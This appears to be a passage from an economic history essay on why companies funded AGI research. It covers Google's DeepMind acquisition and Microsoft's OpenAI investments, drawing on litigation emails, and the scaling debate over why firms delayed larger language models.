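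Google may have bought DeepMind mainly to get scarce researchers. It had already spent $44 million on Hinton and his students, whose company had nothing else to sell, and Huxiu describes keeping Hassabis as the central condition of the DeepMind deal. A company can value researchers this highly without estimating when AGI will arrive or what it would earn, so the purchase is weak evidence that Google as a company expected AGI, whatever Page believed. Google probably paid part of the price to keep scientists from joining Facebook, as they might well have done otherwise.

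The sale also shows how investors could profit from AGI research without waiting for AGI. Hodson puts the return for Thiel and the other early investors at 5,000%, which would turn $2.3 million into about $117 million. They made it in little more than three years, from a company with hardly any revenue. Salant described this kind of sale, in which a newcomer does the research and an established company buys the result. Goertzel's investors could have hoped for a similar return only if a large company had wanted his team.

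DeepMind had also produced the kind of demonstration that Goertzel wanted. In December 2013, at the main machine-learning conference, it presented a program that taught itself to play old Atari video games. The program used reinforcement learning, trying different actions and gradually favouring those that raised its score. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of blocks, it eventually learned to send the ball behind the wall. Hodson points out that the skill was narrow, and that moving the paddle slightly higher would have made the program fail. But anyone could watch it improve at several games, whereas investors could not see such progress in a partly built artificial brain.

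### The safety conditions

Hassabis and his co-founders asked for conditions as well as money. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, which Efrati reported at the time, and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. DeepMind would also stay in London and run its own research.

Hodson later learned of a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. If DeepMind ever built AGI, the contract would put the core technology under the control of the ethics board, so Google couldn't take it over alone. One of his sources said that all three of DeepMind's founders were on the board. Companies rarely buy a business and agree not to control its most valuable future product. Page may have accepted these terms because he trusted Hassabis, but Google was also giving up little in its executives' eyes if they thought AGI was unlikely or very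 distant.

The arrangement started to fail almost at once. In 2015 DeepMind held a safety meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Both men heard DeepMind's plans, and both backed OpenAI when it launched at the end of that year. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. He had hoped the best researchers would work on AGI in a single, careful project, but the meeting may have helped create his main rival.

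### Facebook's lab and Vicarious

When Zuckerberg couldn't buy a leading AI lab, he started one. In December 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had done some of the most important early work on neural networks for recognising images. LeCun was in a good position to bargain, so he kept his university post, stayed in New York and insisted that the lab publish its research. He worked for the company until 2025.

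LeCun also tried to recruit Koray Kavukcuoglu, his former doctoral student, from DeepMind, but Kavukcuoglu stayed. More than twelve years later, Google made him senior vice president of the whole division (Deccan Chronicle, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role*, 2026). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in the same reorganisation. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) says the reorganisation came after delays to new models and several prominent departures.

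Facebook probably published its research to attract scientists, who care about their reputations and might otherwise have stayed at their universities, even though publishing made it harder to keep the profits. Hiring them also fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a company needs its own researchers to use discoveries made elsewhere. Facebook could use image recognition immediately, because its users uploaded hundreds of millions of photographs a day. Hiring LeCun was therefore much safer than investing in DeepMind in 2010, since his lab could pay for itself even if AGI never arrived.

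Some technology founders also made riskier investments with their own money. Vicarious, a Californian start-up founded in 2010, wanted to build AGI by imitating the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in perception and reasoning. In 2012 it raised $15 million from investors including Thiel's Founders Fund and Good Ventures, which manages money for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That same year, Thiel lost interest in investing more in another AGI start-up.

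The round alarmed some people who worried about AI safety. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a forum post, described a scenario in which the round led to $450 million of similar investments over the next ten years, the equivalent of thirty more companies like Vicarious. If a third of that money went to basic research on AGI, it would pay for about 1,500 person-years of work. The post presented this as one of the worst scenarios, but its figure turned out to be low, since Google alone spent more than $450 million on DeepMind in January 2014.

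In 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could read most CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to check that a visitor is human. The following March it raised another $40 million, and Musk and Zuckerberg invested personally. Musk said that he had put money into DeepMind and Vicarious mainly to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return. If so, his investments are better explained as paying for information than as waste or a bid for profit, and $5 million was a small price for someone with several billion dollars.

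Vicarious never had anything like DeepMind's success. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought most of it for about $100 million. A few rich people who mostly knew one another had each picked the projects they liked, and no single organisation had chosen the teams or compared their progress. Someone with Legg's plan in mind could still say that the investments worked as a portfolio should, with one good one making up for several poor ones.

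### DeepMind tries to leave

After the sale, DeepMind had far more money than any earlier AGI project. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff alone. That year it charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for services, including work on cooling Google's data centres, but some people inside Google told Hodson that DeepMind exaggerated how useful that work was. Alphabet was less patient with some other long-term investments. It paused Google Fiber, its internet service, when it became clear that the project would take decades to make a return.

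Even so, Hassabis and Suleyman wanted to get out of Google. They still didn't trust a large corporation with AGI, and Mallaby describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Page's successor as Google's chief executive, who cared more about nearer-term results. Google also began to absorb parts of DeepMind. In November 2018 it took over the health division, which Suleyman had led, and DeepMind's partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's products. DeepMind said that no contracts would move without the hospitals' consent, but Hodson found that employees were angry and more planned to leave.

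The founders turned to Hoffman, who pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind become independent. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book, says that lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to persuade Google to let the lab go. The pledge was far larger than Thiel's first investment of $2.3 million. But DeepMind lost about $360 million in 2017, so the money would have lasted less than three years even if costs had stopped rising. Google also owned the whole company and had no obligation to sell.

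The talks failed, and when the news came out in May 2021, The Verge reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would now oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. DeepMind's spokesperson said only that it had "discussed and explored different structures" over the years, and that it had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

Staying with Google may have been better for DeepMind's finances. Axios argues that Google's cash later became one of DeepMind's main advantages, because the lab could do research without constantly looking for new investors. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered less than a month of losses at that rate, and an independent DeepMind would soon have had to raise more.

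## Why did Microsoft fund OpenAI despite its doubts?

While DeepMind's founders were trying to get out of Google, OpenAI's founders were finding that they needed the backing of a company that large. They had set up OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm. Two years earlier, Microsoft had turned down a smaller deal with OpenAI because it expected to lose about $150 million on it.

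### The missing billion

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion so that they wouldn't sound hopeless, and said he would cover whatever other donors didn't, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published. The non-profit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

Musk has given different figures for his own contribution to OpenAI. In a 2023 post, he said he had donated $100 million (Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). In court, he said it was roughly $38 million, made up of quarterly donations and the rent on OpenAI's office (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

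Donations on this scale could pay researchers, but OpenAI's founders soon wanted far more computing power than they had planned for. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, told Musk that large clusters of computers mattered less than ideas. By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had about 100,000. In these emails, which OpenAI (2024) released during its dispute with Musk, he also guessed that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Ten billion dollars is about seventy times what the non-profit ever raised.

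According to Brockman's notes, Musk told him in November 2017 that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion. Musk also complained that he had supplied about 70% of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces the notes.

By then Musk had stopped giving too. He usually donated $5 million a quarter, but in August 2017 his money manager held back the payment and Musk told him to keep holding it, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He and the other founders were negotiating over a for-profit company to raise the money. Musk wanted most of the shares and to be chief executive, but the others would not give him that much control. Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million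 in donations but got just under $50 million (The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The founders also considered raising $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency, but dropped the idea.

Musk thought Tesla should absorb OpenAI. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, whom he had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla, wrote to him arguing for drastic action. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI could not spend as much as Google, and that publishing its research might even make things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale. Arrow had described the same problem for companies, but OpenAI's was more severe because it intended to give its results away.

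Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. That December, he told the remaining founders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He said it had zero chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change. By then, Altman was already working on a deal with Microsoft.

### How the emails became public

Musk, who by then had started a rival AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit purpose and Microsoft of helping. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims against both companies without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

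The case produced an unusually detailed record of a company deciding whether to fund AGI research. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents for one article. But lawyers chose the exhibits to win a lawsuit. Musk's side wanted evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was changing its purpose, while OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had supported a for-profit company as long as he could run it. Microsoft's lawyer told jurors at the start that they would hear little from his client, according to The American Lawyer (2026).

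None of them had much reason to show the jury an ordinary forecast of what AGI might be worth to Microsoft, so Microsoft may have made one even if the exhibits contain none.

### A discount that grew too large

Microsoft had no part in OpenAI's launch, but Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was listed as a donor. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft. The company's cloud business, Azure, was trying to catch up with Amazon's.

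Amazon had sold OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for the same price, and OpenAI switched. In an internal presentation that August, Microsoft described the deal as a chance to win a well-known customer, improve Azure's reputation and attract new developers. Although the discount was worth $50 million, Microsoft expected to lose only $15 million over three years, which implies that supplying the computing would cost it about $25 million. But OpenAI used up the three-year allowance in half the time.

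In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a leading professional at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Nadella congratulated Altman, who then asked for help with the full five-on-five game, promising "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Altman said the project would take about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices. OpenAI could pay for only some of it.

Nadella forwarded the request to colleagues and asked how he should reply. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, wanted to say yes if the deal broke even or if he could reasonably count the loss as marketing. He thought support from Altman and Musk would help Azure grow. But his team found that Microsoft would lose about $150 million, which he called a "non-starter". He told Nadella by email that, to make financial sense, the deal would have to bring in at least $500 million in extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't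 get more efficiently another way. *Microsoft was worried OpenAI would run off to Amazon and ‘shit-talk’ Azure* (Warren, 2026) quotes the email.

With $500 million in extra revenue, Microsoft would have had to keep 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit to recover the loss. Zander's test was a sensible way to judge a discount for a famous customer. It left out the value of anything OpenAI might discover, which made sense as long as Microsoft had no right to use the discoveries.

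Microsoft declined, and OpenAI ran the Dota project on Google's computers. Altman then proposed that OpenAI share its technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in return for more support. The Xbox team liked the idea but wouldn't cover the $35 million to $50 million of computing OpenAI wanted, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*.

### Doubts about AGI and fear of Amazon

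Nadella returned to the subject in January 2018, writing that Musk was telling people OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs and that OpenAI was clearly pushing AI further than anyone at Microsoft or among its customers. But he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead (Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026)). He complained that Microsoft was renting out hardware at a discount and learning nothing that improved its own work.

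His colleagues were more doubtful. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and thought OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of a breakthrough. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, had tried to interest Brockman in AI that extends human abilities instead of beating people at games. He suspected OpenAI wanted to show how AI could crush humans because Musk wanted everyone to worry about it.

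The skeptics at Microsoft were right that AGI wasn't imminent, and OpenAI's work on Dota 2 wasn't obviously worth $300 million to a software company. But they may have been mistaken to judge OpenAI by the project it was working on at the time, because a few researchers there would soon get much better results with language.

The executives also worried about what would happen if they refused. OpenAI staff had recently been seen near Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. Scott feared that they would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Azure on the way out, though he wasn't sure that preventing this was worth the price. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon and then produce a major innovation that a competitor could use. He argued that Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would create nothing unique and valuable.

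Zander was describing pre-emption, but his colleagues thought the danger was too unlikely to justify spending much to avoid it. Microsoft did not expand the deal.

### Google's lead

Over the next eighteen months, OpenAI became an organization Microsoft could invest in. Scott was suspicious at first. In March 2018 he wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its plan for a commercial arm, since they had presumably paid for open research. Musk's lawyers emphasized this email. Scott testified that the donor he had in mind was Hoffman, a friend who sat on Microsoft's board. Later in 2018, Scott learned over dinner with Altman that Hoffman was investing in the commercial arm and joining the non-profit's board (GeekWire). The commercial arm opened in March 2019, with a cap on how much its investors could earn.

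Scott had also changed his mind about the research. On 12 June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain when they were competing over game-playing stunts. "That was a mistake," he wrote. The labs had used the computing systems they built for that work to train language models, and Microsoft couldn't easily copy the results.

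Scott's example was BERT, a language model that Google had described publicly. Microsoft had the design, but its systems were so inadequate that it took about six months to train its own copy of the larger version. Google had already had the model for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and start on something bigger. One of Microsoft's measures of how well Google Search answered questions had jumped by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's automatic suggestions were getting "scarily good". Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella copied in the finance chief, Amy Hood, and said the email explained why he wanted to invest.

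*Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) is an email that became public through an antitrust case against Google, with much of it redacted. The legible parts are about search, email and infrastructure and do not mention AGI.

The BERT episode also complicates Arrow's argument that information is cheap to copy. Google gave the information away, but even Microsoft needed half a year to use it. That delay protected some of the profit Google made from its research, and made a team that already knew how to train large models more valuable to Microsoft.

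Later that month Scott and Hood formally asked the board for $1 billion. Scott wrote that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to run its own program without OpenAI, and that building one would be slow and risky. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of computers to build. Google's own researchers already filled that role for Google. OpenAI's demand for computing, which had annoyed Scott in 2018, was now one of his main reasons to invest.

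Gates disagreed. Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself, but that he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Nadella testified after the choice had proved right, so hindsight may have made it sound more confident than it was. Scott's June email does at least confirm that they were thinking about language models.

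Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest another $1 billion, and in return became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to its technology. The two companies also agreed to develop supercomputers together (Fortune (2019)). Because Microsoft had supplied 85% of the for-profit arm's capital, it could veto a merger or a change of structure. Hood was unimpressed by the cap on profits, pointing out that it was larger than 90% of public companies. She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure than from its capped return.

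The terms resolved most of the complaints from 2018. Microsoft would now have rights to the technology, engineers who learned from the work and a customer that couldn't leave for Amazon. The $1 billion also isn't directly comparable to the $150 million loss that Zander had rejected, because it bought a stake in OpenAI, which would spend part of the money on Azure. The loss would have brought Microsoft only publicity and whatever extra customers it attracted.

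### Larger commitments

The two companies built their first AI supercomputer within six months, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, but did not disclose the investment for almost two years. During the negotiations Altman told Microsoft that he would like "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

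Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that the goal staff cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told them that Nadella and Scott needed to see it to justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. That revenue was only 1% of $10 billion, so it could hardly have justified the investment by itself. Microsoft probably wanted proof that customers would pay for the technology at all.

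Microsoft invested the $10 billion in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, bringing its commitments to $13 billion. ChatGPT's success made the investment look safer, but it wasn't the original reason. Nadella was already preparing for the investment in April 2022, when he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the better business.

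In court, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" (GeekWire). Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Gates's alternative therefore became harder to pursue as the partnership grew.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that the planning documents from early 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion. Nadella stressed that the return could just as easily have been zero. If those had been the only two outcomes, a one-in-seven chance of success would have been enough to break even on average, ignoring the years of waiting, and an executive could believe in those odds without expecting AGI.

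The $13 billion is only part of what Microsoft has spent. Michael Wetter, who leads its corporate development, testified that the total would exceed $100 billion by June 2026, including data centres and the cost of hosting OpenAI's work.

### Which motive mattered most

Rivalry with Google best explains the timing of Microsoft's investment. Fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon had not persuaded Microsoft to spend more in 2018, but by 2019 it could see the effect of Google's lead in Google's products, and its own engineers had struggled to catch up. A build-up of spare cash is a poor explanation, because Microsoft could have afforded Altman's request in 2017. Microsoft might have invested a little earlier, though, if OpenAI had had shares to sell before it created its for-profit arm.

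Microsoft's reaction to the November 2023 crisis also suggests that rivalry was a motive. OpenAI's board fired Altman, and most of the staff seemed ready to follow him. Within a day Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary to employ them, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Nadella later said that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor.

Cloud sales were a motive throughout, but in 2017 they weren't enough on their own, and Zander's calculation was clearly unfavorable. By 2019 they helped justify the price, since Hood expected Azure to earn most of the money. Reputation seems to have mattered most at the beginning, when Microsoft took a $15 million loss to partner with Musk and Altman, but by 2018 Scott saw little benefit to the brand.

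Belief in AGI is the motive with the least support in the documents. When the companies announced the deal in 2019, Altman said that creating AGI would be the most important technological development in human history, and Nadella spoke of keeping it safe and widely available. In private, Microsoft's executives wrote about Google's products and Microsoft's own infrastructure. Executives who doubted in 2018 that AGI was imminent could still have thought it might arrive eventually, and Nadella or Scott may have said so in meetings that produced no emails. But Microsoft also accepted the clause that would have ended its rights once OpenAI reached AGI, which would have been a strange concession if it was investing mainly to own a share of AGI.

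Microsoft's executives were mostly trying to catch up with Google. But because the company paid for the computers OpenAI's researchers used in trying to build AGI, it became one of the largest funders of AGI research.

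## Why did companies that could afford large language models hold back?

Microsoft's 2019 investment helped pay for GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The computing to train it cost about $5 million. Google, Amazon and Facebook could each have afforded a model 100 times larger, and OpenAI had published its method, but more than three years passed before any of them built one. Something other than a lack of money or a secret method must have held them back.

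### The scaling hypothesis

OpenAI used much the same design for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, its 2019 model, but made the network more than 100 times larger. GPT-3 could often do a task, such as translating a sentence or unscrambling an anagram, after seeing a few examples in its instructions. OpenAI hadn't built in anything to teach it this skill.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, presents GPT-3 as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, which few researchers held at the time. The hypothesis is that models will keep gaining general ability as they get larger and are trained with more compute and data. The strong form is that once researchers have found a design that works at any size, they can reach AGI mainly by making it bigger.

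In Gwern's explanation, a model trained to predict text first learns which letters and words are common, which quickly removes most of its mistakes. The remaining mistakes are harder to fix. If a character in a story puts ice cream in a freezer, a model that predicts it will melt will do badly on the next sentence, and has to learn something about freezers to improve. A model that predicted text as well as people do would therefore need to understand most of what they understand. Gwern had long found this argument too much like a magic trick, because it includes no estimate of how much text or compute the process would take.

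OpenAI's researchers had measured how quickly larger models improve. They scored each model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and fitted a formula:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer doing a quadrillion calculations a second. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. With 100 times as much compute, the loss would fall to 1.39, a drop of about 20%. Doubling the compute would reduce the loss by only 3%.

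The formula doesn't show what a model with a loss of 1.39 could do that GPT-3 couldn't. Gwern wrote that he didn't know and knew of nobody who did. Even an executive who trusted the formula completely would have had to guess what the improvement was worth.

### Jones's forecast

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, thought executives would make that guess quickly. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), he put GPT-3's cost at $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on R&D and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. GPT-3's total cost was less than 0.04% of each company's combined $40 billion, and a $1 billion model 100 times larger would take 2.5%. R&D and capital expenditure overlap, so the combined figure counts some money twice, but even if the true total were half as large, the larger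 model would take only 5% of it.

Jones pointed out that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from market. He expected GPT-3 to trigger "100x larger projects at Google, Facebook and the like, with timelines measured in months".

Jones also considered the obstacles to building larger models. A model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would need about 10 trillion words or parts of words to learn from, but the world's 130 million books alone contain more than that. Running it would cost about $2 per page of output, which is cheap compared with a human writer. He was less sure that engineers could soon connect 500,000 chips instead of 500. OpenAI's researchers expected their formula to stop working at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. A model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would need 364,000.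 Jones mentioned this limit but suspected he had misunderstood it.

Nine months later, nobody had announced a project close to that size. Google had published a model with many times more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), but the model used only a small part of its network for each word and needed far less compute than its size suggested. Jones now called his post "pretty 'shrill'". He had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 about as strongly as he had, but he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything to work on AI safety. He still believed that the companies could afford much larger projects, but he wrote that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought", and he wasn't unhappy about that.

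Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that December, used about 159 times as much. Both estimates are imprecise, so GPT-4 may also have reached 100 times. The 100-fold increase that Jones expected within "months" therefore took between 32 and 40 months, and OpenAI got close to it before any of the companies he had expected to overtake OpenAI.

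### Cotra's spending assumptions

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also started from what companies could afford, but looked further ahead. Her 2020 report estimated when somebody would be able to pay for enough compute to train an AI that would transform the economy. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects the report's assumptions about spending.

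Cotra wrote that the leading companies each had about $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth roughly ten times that. She thought they could borrow up to half their market value, and that their share of the economy would grow if AI kept improving. By 2040, she thought, one of them might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single project. She expected the final training run to take between a tenth and a half of that budget, so she estimated its cost at about $100 billion. After that, she expected spending to grow more slowly, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP, which she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

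| By | Cotra's figure for the most expensive training run | Known run for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | $20 million | GPT-3, about $5 million |
| End of 2021 | $80 million | GPT-4 (released 2023), about $80 million at rental prices |
| 2025 | $1 billion | Grok 4, about $490 million |
| 2040 | about $100 billion | |

The GPT-4 figure depends on how the hardware is priced. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the final training run at $40 million, which covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during training. Cloud rental prices, which Cotra used, give results about twice as high on average. By that measure, spending reached $80 million about a year later than she assumed.

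Cotra's forecast for 2025 was also too high. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, cost half of the $1 billion she predicted. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive run with a published estimate was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. However, Cotra expected companies to keep the models from their largest runs to themselves, so her forecast may have been more accurate than the public estimates suggest.

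Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Ajeya Cotra estimated fairly accurately how fast spending would grow. Her large mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was around 200%.

Forecasters with good records predicted spending less accurately, even though they had two more years of evidence. In a tournament that ended in October 2022, these "superforecasters" predicted that the most expensive AI experiment by the end of 2024 would use $35 million of compute. Less than five months after the tournament, OpenAI released GPT-4, which cost more. Hadshar reports that many of the forecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that the big companies were cutting back. Cotra's approach of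 asking what the companies could afford proved a better guide to the next five years, though Jones had found it a poor guide to the next few months.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google was the obvious company to build a larger GPT-3. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design that OpenAI used, and it had two of the world's best AI labs. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that neither lab believed in scaling as OpenAI did, each for its own reason.

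In his view, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on the chance that general abilities might appear, though it would build a very large model if it expected to use it in a product like Google Translate. DeepMind did want AGI, but expected to build it part by part, finding the right algorithm for each of the brain's abilities and then fitting them together. Each part could be large and expensive, but researchers had to invent it first, and a giant text predictor did little to help with that.

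DeepMind's earlier spending supports this. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) shows that the first two models trained with more than 10²³ calculations were both DeepMind programs for playing the board game Go, published in 2017. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, used about half as much compute as GPT-3, by OpenAI's estimate. So three years before GPT-3, DeepMind already had the computers and was willing to use them on a single project, but it lacked a reason to use them for predicting text.

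Google Brain's record is more mixed. In 2019 it trained a language model about eight times larger than GPT-2 and concluded that size was an important part of progress. Early in 2020, months before GPT-3, Google published Meena, a chatbot that also used about 10²³ calculations. Google didn't dismiss large language models, but it was not nearly interested enough to fund a $1 billion project.

Gwern also thought OpenAI had less to lose than DeepMind. It could never have matched DeepMind's staff or funding, so if scaling failed, it would only have remained a minor lab. DeepMind could count on Google's money for years and did not need to take the risk. If this is right, Google's wealth made a large investment in scaling easier to afford but less urgent.

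Gwern judged the labs from outside, mostly by what their researchers published and wrote on Twitter. In 2020 he doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race, and at first this was a better forecast than Jones's. But he described OpenAI's competitors as too "hidebound" to admit their mistake until it was too late. Two years later, in the comments on Jones's post, he wrote that both of Google's labs had "moved enormously towards scaling". He thought DeepMind had changed its mind fairly quickly, citing its language models Gopher and Chinchilla. The researchers seem to have been waiting for better evidence more than being stubborn. Even Sutskever had told Musk in 2016 that ideas mattered more than large clusters of computers.

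### Reasons to wait

A company could also accept that scaling worked and still doubt that it would pay. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a forum post, argues that most businesses get by with simple models, and that each increase in size brings less improvement than the one before. A program that is supposed to do any job is also much harder to test than one that does three. The post also gives a reason to spend anyway. The best search engine may earn 100 times as much as the second best, so a small improvement can be worth a great deal.

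One of Jones's readers couldn't think what Google would do with GPT-3, which probably cost far more to run than the program that suggested phrases in Gmail. The reader also wondered how many people at Google could approve a $15 million project. Another reader thought there was more than a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back. Someone replied that a 70% chance of being first to a trillion-dollar technology easily justified spending $1 billion. At those odds, the project would break even on average if success brought in $1.43 billion.

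That calculation assumes the winner could keep the profits, which was doubtful. Jones noted that trained models, unlike new drugs, had no legal protection against imitation. Rivals caught up with GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta (formerly Facebook) released OPT-175B, a model of the same size that researchers could download. Rahman and colleagues count 21 models from 2022 that used more than 10²³ calculations, and 42 from 2023. A company that expected this had good reason to let somebody else go first. But copying was no harder in 2023, when Google spent heavily anyway, so easy copying can't explain why Google changed course.

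Chip supply was a more practical obstacle. By Jones's estimate, the chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1% of what NVIDIA, the main supplier, sold to data centres in a quarter. A single model 100 times larger would have needed a whole quarter's sales, and several companies trying at once could have used up the supply. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the training run, so Jones's $1 billion was realistic as an up-front price. Getting chips was less of a problem for Google, which designed its own AI chips and already owned many of them. Its main sacrifice in a large training run was that other teams couldn't use the chips for a few months. A shortage could have delayed Meta, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind took until GPT-3 to become interested.

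Google also had reason to fear the product itself, because a chatbot could take over searches that brought in advertising revenue, an example of Arrow's replacement effect. This better explains why Google didn't release a chatbot than why nobody trained a larger model. Language models also helped Google's existing business, as Microsoft had noticed when BERT improved Google's search results. Meta had no search business to protect, and it didn't build a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 either.

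In May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. They would use them behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, while start-ups produced the striking applications. A company can train a model privately without risking its reputation, though it has less reason to do so if it doesn't dare to sell the result.

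Of these explanations, doubt about the value of larger models fits the evidence best. It applied to every company, was reasonable in 2020, and weakened as results came in. Gwern's account is a version of this explanation in which each lab's existing plans made language models look less valuable than they were. Chip shortages and the difficulty of connecting so many chips probably added some delay, and would have made Jones's timetable hard to meet even if every executive had agreed with him.

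### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was a somewhat improved version of a model that OpenAI already offered, with a more convenient website, and Gwern writes that nobody inside or outside the company foresaw how popular it would be. Although researchers learned little about scaling from it, executives learned that a great many people wanted to use a language model and that a rival already had one. This gave them a much stronger motive to pre-empt competitors.

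Gwern later annotated his 2022 predictions and called the one about bad publicity his most important mistake. He compared ChatGPT to Sputnik and wrote that it "panicked all the giants" into dropping their caution. In 2010, Goertzel had hoped for a Sputnik that would make investors take AGI seriously, though ChatGPT was a consumer product from a lab that Microsoft had already funded.

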